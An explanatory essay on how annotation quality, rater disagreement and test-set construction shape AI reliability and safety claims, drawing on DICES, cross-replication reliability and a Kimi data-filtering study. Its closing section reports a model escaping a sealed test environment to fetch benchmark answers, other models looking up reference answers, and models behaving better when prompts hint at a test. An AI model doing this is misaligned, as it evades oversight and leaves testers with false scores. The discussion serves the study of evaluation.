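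The percentages are approximate for several reasons. The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation", which favors papers that emphasize their annotation, so reporting in the wider literature may be worse. The model's answers matched a carefully checked human reference about 80 percent of the time. People disagreed most about details that require interpretation, including recruitment and the availability of guidelines, so the figures for those two, which are among the most striking in the table, are also among the least reliable. Finally, 44.2 percent of the papers in the audit concerned open-ended text generation, but only 9.8 percent of those in the human reference did, so the researchers tested the model on very few papers of this kind.

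More fundamentally, a team may train its raters well and not report it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that missing information doesn't show missing care. Still, the gap between 90.4 and 18.7 percent is too large for the errors above to explain. Documentation is also part of data work, so the narrower charge that teams neglect documentation holds up.

### The case for quantity over care

The field may have good reason to neglect data quality. If an extra million rough examples improve a model more than a thousand careful ones, and cost less, then polishing data is a waste of talent. Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made the classic case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), which Aroyo named in her 2023 keynote as the start of the field's focus on quantity. They compared the Brown Corpus, a million words of English that linguists had annotated by hand, with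 a trillion-word collection that Google had taken from web pages. The web text was full of uncorrected misspellings and broken sentences, but they argued that its size more than made up for these flaws. The later success of language models trained on enormous amounts of web text makes their position look very strong.

More data can make up for random labeling errors, but not for systematic ones. Suppose that 70 percent of emails containing a certain phrase are spam, and that tired raters flip one label in ten at random. The recorded share of spam will be about 66 percent (63 percent correctly marked, plus 3 percent wrongly). Chance could hide the pattern in a few dozen emails, but from a million the filter will learn quite reliably that the phrase suggests spam, despite the raters' mistakes. But if the instructions tell raters to mark every newsletter as spam, a million more newsletters will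 only reinforce the error. Much of what worries Aroyo and her co-authors is systematic error.

Experiments that hold other things equal have mixed results. In DataPerf's speech contest, a program chooses a few recordings from a large and noisy collection to train a fixed word detector, whose score runs from 0 to 1. One method, Cleanlab, rejects recordings that look mislabelled. For English, 25 recordings chosen by Cleanlab gave a score of 0.49, better than the 0.41 from 60 recordings chosen by a rival method. For Portuguese, the rival's 60 recordings scored higher, 0.52 to 0.47. They also scored higher for Indonesian, where Cleanlab's advantage with equal numbers of recordings was only 0.01. These experiments compare only two methods on tiny training sets, but they show that better selection sometimes, though not always, beats more data.

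Larger studies have tested what happens when heavy filtering leaves a developer with so little good data that it has to train on the same examples repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that, for models that learn from images and captions, good data quickly loses value when repeated. A developer with enough computing power does better to add fresh data of lower quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found a more favorable result for language models. With the same amount of training and a suitably adjusted procedure, up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset could beat one pass over the unfiltered version, which was ten times larger. How hard to filter seems to depend on the kind of model, the training procedure and the available computing power, and these results contradict any general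 rule that quality beats quantity.

They don't quite test Aroyo's case either, because this sort of filtering is mostly automatic, and a developer can do it without asking where the data came from or documenting anything. The researchers judged which dataset was better by training models on each and running them on benchmarks, so the comparison also relies on test data that somebody had to get right. A developer can reasonably decide that rough training data is good enough, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the test set, because repeating the same mistake across a larger test set only makes the wrong result more precise.

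### Models as annotators

A newer objection is that models may soon make careful human labelling unnecessary. In the annotation audit, for example, preparing the human reference of 72 tasks took about €6,300 of people's time, or nearly €90 a task. Running the model on 2,667 tasks cost €8,300, or about €3 a task.

The model's labels also look comparable in quality to human ones. Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model scored 0.606 against the final human labels, while individual people scored 0.585 against one another.

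That comparison slightly favors the model. Discussion had removed many individual mistakes from the final labels, so they were easier to match than another person's first attempt. When the researchers compared the model with individual annotators' original answers, it matched them exactly 74.8 percent of the time, while people matched each other 79.2 percent. The model's alpha was still slightly higher than the alpha between people, at 0.602. These results suggest that the model was about as good as one trained annotator at this job, and that both were only moderately consistent.

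The task also suited a model fairly well, since the answers were mostly in the text. But whether a joke is offensive depends on who is asked, so a model that reproduces the most common answer can't replace a varied group of raters. AI companies also still pay for professionals' judgment even though they have access to the best models, presumably because the models can't yet supply all of it.

Even in the audit, people had to make the reference labels before anyone could tell whether the model was good enough. Twelve annotators discussed at length what each category meant. If they had shared a misunderstanding, for example about what counts as training a rater, a model that followed their written definitions would have scored well and repeated the mistake across all 2,667 tasks.

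## What flawed data does to claims of reliability and safety

When a company announces that a model is 95 percent accurate, the figure is how often the model's output matches one particular set of labels. Sambasivan and colleagues call this goodness-of-fit, and engineers measure it with accuracy or related scores such as F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Goodness-of-data is how well the labelled examples match the world. A model can have very good fit even when its data is terrible, and no fit score will reveal the problem.

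Sambasivan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that predicts where poachers will strike. A team takes whatever records of past poaching it has, trains the model on some of them and tests it on the rest. If all the records come from one strip of forest near a ranger station, the model can fit the test records perfectly and still fail anywhere else. Wildlife developers told the researchers that their own data had left out whether a person in the records was a villager, a ranger or a poacher, whether an area was farmland or forest, and where the water was. The developers learned only afterwards that they needed these facts.

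### Missing cases

Test sets can also become narrow when people clean them. Aroyo and colleagues point out that when raters disagree about an example, benchmark builders often replace the disagreement with a single label or drop the example, and dropping it makes the test easier.

A hypothetical model gets 95 percent of clear cases right and 60 percent of disputed ones. If its makers drop the disputed cases from the test, they will report 95 percent accuracy. If disputed cases make up 30 percent of real use, accuracy in use is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 percent, and users will see about three times as many errors as the reported figure implies.

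The ranking of models can change too. A rival that is right on 93 percent of clear cases and 75 percent of disputed ones would score lower on the benchmark of clear cases, but it would be right 87.6 percent of the time in use. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would therefore pick the worse model.

Putting the disputed cases back is hard because someone has to decide the right answer. If two doctors disagree about a blurry scan, a later biopsy may show who was right. But when people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, "60 percent correct" means only that the model's answer matched the majority's 60 percent of the time.

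Some cases are missing from test data because nobody thought of them. In a 2021 post, Aroyo and Paritosh called the resulting errors "unknown unknowns". The model is confident but wrong, so its own uncertainty estimates don't flag these errors. Their contest, CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), asked people to search a large public collection of photographs for images that models misjudge. People can notice oddities in a picture that no one had planned to test for. But because the contestants were looking for failures, the images they found can't show how common failures are.

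A recent test that Aroyo did not work on uses a similar principle and has the same limitation. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) aimed to find questions that are easy for people but that the best models still get wrong. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants.

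The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The lower figure still matters to someone who runs the same task every day and needs it to work each time.

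Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. A buyer whose work is mostly reading images could not see this from an average over all the questions.

The exam shows how much a claim of reliability depends on the choice of test questions and the scoring rule, but it doesn't show that poor training data caused any of these failures. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is looking for more such questions through a public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

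### Labels that don't carry over

A test can include all the right cases and still list wrong answers as correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a separate benchmark of very difficult questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that got all the physics right could score only about 84 percent on those 99 questions, and one that scored much higher would have to be reproducing some of the errors. The review covered only text questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be different in the rest of the exam.

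Many of the judgments that raters make can't be corrected by an expert, the way a physicist can correct a physics answer, so researchers usually check whether the raters agree with one another. A common rule is that agreement should score at least 0.6 on a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that this fixed threshold is unreasonable for subjective tasks with a varied group of raters. They also note that no such score had ever been reported for ImageNet or SQuAD, two of the field's most cited datasets.

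Their alternative is to have a second pool of raters label the same items and then measure agreement between the pools:

κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the share of label pairs that differ when every label from one pool is paired with every label the other pool gave the same item. The expected disagreement is calculated the same way, except that every label from one pool is paired with every label from the other, whether or not they describe the same item. This gives the disagreement that would occur if the labels had nothing to do with the items.

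Suppose two raters in each of two cities watch four video clips and say whether the face in each shows contentment. Both raters in the first city say yes only to clips 1 and 2, and both in the second say yes only to clips 1 and 3. The cities give opposite labels to clips 2 and 3, so the observed disagreement between them is 0.5. Raters in each city say yes to half the clips, so the expected disagreement is also 0.5, and κₓ = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0. Each pool looks flawless on its own because its raters agree perfectly, but the two pools agree no more than chance would predict. If the raters in the second city had said yes to clips 1, 2 and 3, the observed disagreement would be 0.25, the expected disagreement would still be 0.5, and κₓ would be 0.5.

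A low κₓ can be misleading, because raters who often disagree among themselves can't agree closely with another pool. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide κₓ by the square root of the product of the two pools' internal agreement scores. The result is close to 1 when the pools agree with each other about as well as their internal disagreements allow.

They tried this on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, which raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had made using the same clips and the same form. Three of their results look like this:

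| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities (κₓ) | Adjusted κₓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The contentment result is worrying because a team that hired raters only in Kuala Lumpur would have met the usual threshold of 0.6 and could have published its labels as reliable, even though raters in Mexico City would have disagreed about which faces looked content. Awe shows the opposite pattern. Its labels would fail any ordinary reliability check, but raters in different cities disagree only a little more than raters in the same city do, so the problem seems to be the task rather than the choice of city.

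Wong and colleagues picked these emotions from 31 labels for their contrast, so the examples don't show how often agreement within a city fails to hold between cities. It's also unclear from the numbers why it failed for contentment. Raters in the two cities may read faces differently or understand the word differently. Since all three cities used the same form, a high score wouldn't rule out a badly worded question.

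Labelling everything twice would be expensive, so the researchers suggest having trusted raters relabel a random sample of a dataset. That would be enough to catch a problem like the one with contentment before anyone built a product on the data.

### Who decides what is safe

Companies often test a chatbot's safety by having raters judge its replies. When pools of raters disagree, the choice of pool can determine whether a product looks fit for release. In her 2023 keynote, Aroyo described an experiment in which 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations, which people had written to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal in about 20 percent of the conversations, according to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024).

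In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report recruiting 123 raters in the United States. They removed 19 for poor work and based their results on the other 104, who gave 36,400 ratings. Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". Each rater answered 16 detailed questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". This category is wide because the questions covered political bias and the promotion of brands as well as serious harm and hatred.

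When a project treats disagreement as information, removing raters risks discarding some of that information. The team looked for raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Someone who gives 350 identical answers is probably not reading, but a very tolerant rater might sincerely find every conversation safe. The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences from mistakes.

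Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item. Suppose that 30 percent of people would find a certain reply unsafe. In a panel of five randomly chosen raters, the chance that a majority would label it unsafe is about 16 percent (10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 13.2 percent for exactly three raters, plus 2.8 percent for four and 0.2 percent for five). The other panels would label it safe, and about 17 percent of all panels would have no one who objects (0.7⁵). With 104 raters, the share who object would usually fall between 21 and 39 percent, which is close enough for a developer to see that a substantial minority objects to the reply.

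According to AIhub's account of the keynote, the share of conversations without a clear consensus rose to between 23 and 35 percent with 20 to 50 raters, and to around 40 percent or more with fewer than 20. Small panels produce near-ties by chance, so they can make people look more divided than they are. This complicates the advice to treat disagreement as signal, because with five raters a good deal of it will be noise.

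Larger panels also allow comparisons between groups. Davani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, cite research in which South Asian women were 53 percent less likely than White men to rate a conversation safe. A panel of five is too small to reveal such a difference. Even the DICES pool is small for this purpose, with only 21 Asian raters, men and women combined, after the removals. The team also recruited roughly equal numbers from several ethnic groups to compare them, so the overall 33 percent isn't an estimate of what Americans in general think.

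One way to score a model on a question that splits the public is to test how well it predicts the split. *SimBench* (2025) uses a larger companion set of 990 conversations, with raters from India and the United States, to test how well language models can simulate human answers. This is possible only because the DICES team published the individual votes. However, a model could predict people's answers well and still give replies that many of them find unsafe.

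### Crowds and experts

One objection is that some safety questions aren't matters of opinion. Whether a recipe would produce a poisonous gas depends on chemistry, and asking a hundred people who don't know the chemistry is no better than asking one. For questions like this, a company needs experts and written rules, and a spread of votes would only add confusion.

Aroyo's team compared the crowd's labels with expert labels. A trust and safety specialist at the company labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a group of five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30 percent of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent.

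The researchers see this as a reason to collect both kinds of label, so that raters and experts can work out together what counts as safe. In the keynote, Aroyo went further and argued that a crowd is more informative than a single expert, because a developer can distinguish a 95 percent vote from a 70 percent vote, while one expert can only say yes or no.

The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. If anything, it supports the other side, since a company that relied on the crowd's majority would have passed about 105 conversations that its specialists considered unsafe. The specialists may have spotted dangers that ordinary people missed. They may also have applied company policy, which they help to write, more strictly than the public would want. The 34 percent figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It also isn't a rate for everyday chatbot use, because the team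 chose a balanced mix of conversations with safe and unsafe labels.

Some of the gap may come from the majority rule rather than the crowd. If 45 percent of raters call a reply unsafe, the majority label is "safe", but no sensible company would ignore that many objections. It could investigate any reply that more than, say, 20 percent of raters object to. The votes can help the company set that threshold, but it still has to decide how much harm to tolerate.

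Davani and Prabhakaran, who thank Aroyo among their colleagues, concede that universal baseline values such as human rights may sometimes be desirable. It seems right for experts to set the minimum standard for dangers that can be established as fact, and for no vote to lower it. For insults, stereotypes and the like, it seems right to rely on the people targeted, who know something that the experts don't.

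### Removing dangerous training data

Developers can also try to make a model safer by changing its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. It published a comparison with a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on a test of exploiting real software flaws, while the version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

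This kind of comparison is rare, and it's good evidence that the choice of data matters. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But the model had outperformed the old one by 57.2 points, and the cuts erased only 9.5 of those, about a sixth.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot did not intend to train its model to hack. It found security material scattered through its general training data and security tasks among its later exercises, and it removed both while keeping ordinary programming. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, so a model that becomes very good at programming will probably also learn a lot about breaking software. Removing the rest of its hacking ability might require removing its programming ability too.

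The experiment doesn't show the most that filtering could achieve, because Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and filtered the data only in the later stages of training. The new model kept whatever the base had already learned about security. Filtering from the start might work better, but it would cost much more.

Under this test's scoring rule, a model passed a task if it succeeded within three attempts. That would be a generous standard for an office assistant, whose users want the right answer every time, but it is the relevant one for hacking because an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once.

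### What better data cannot settle

Even with perfect labels, a test can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a model handled all 350 of the DICES conversations safely and every label was right. Its true failure rate on similar conversations could still plausibly be as high as 0.85 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a service with a million such conversations a day, that would mean up to 8,500 failures daily. Narrowing the range would take many more test cases.

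A model can also get around a test. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped its sealed test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers, according to Constantin. Even if the questions and labels were flawless, a score obtained that way would not show whether the model could solve the problems. Testers who keep good records can catch this. On one of its benchmarks, Moonshot gave a zero to runs in which rival models had looked up the reference answers, Maier notes.

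A model that behaves better when something in a prompt suggests a test is harder to catch. Using a test score to predict behavior in real use assumes that the model will treat similar requests the same way in both settings. If it doesn't, the score can accurately measure how the model behaves in tests but not how it behaves in use. Better data helps a little, because test questions taken from real use contain fewer clues that they are a test. But testers can remove only the clues they know about, and a clean result looks the same whether the model is safe or has noticed a clue they missed. To tell these apart, they need evidence from outside the test set, such as records of the model's behavior in real use.
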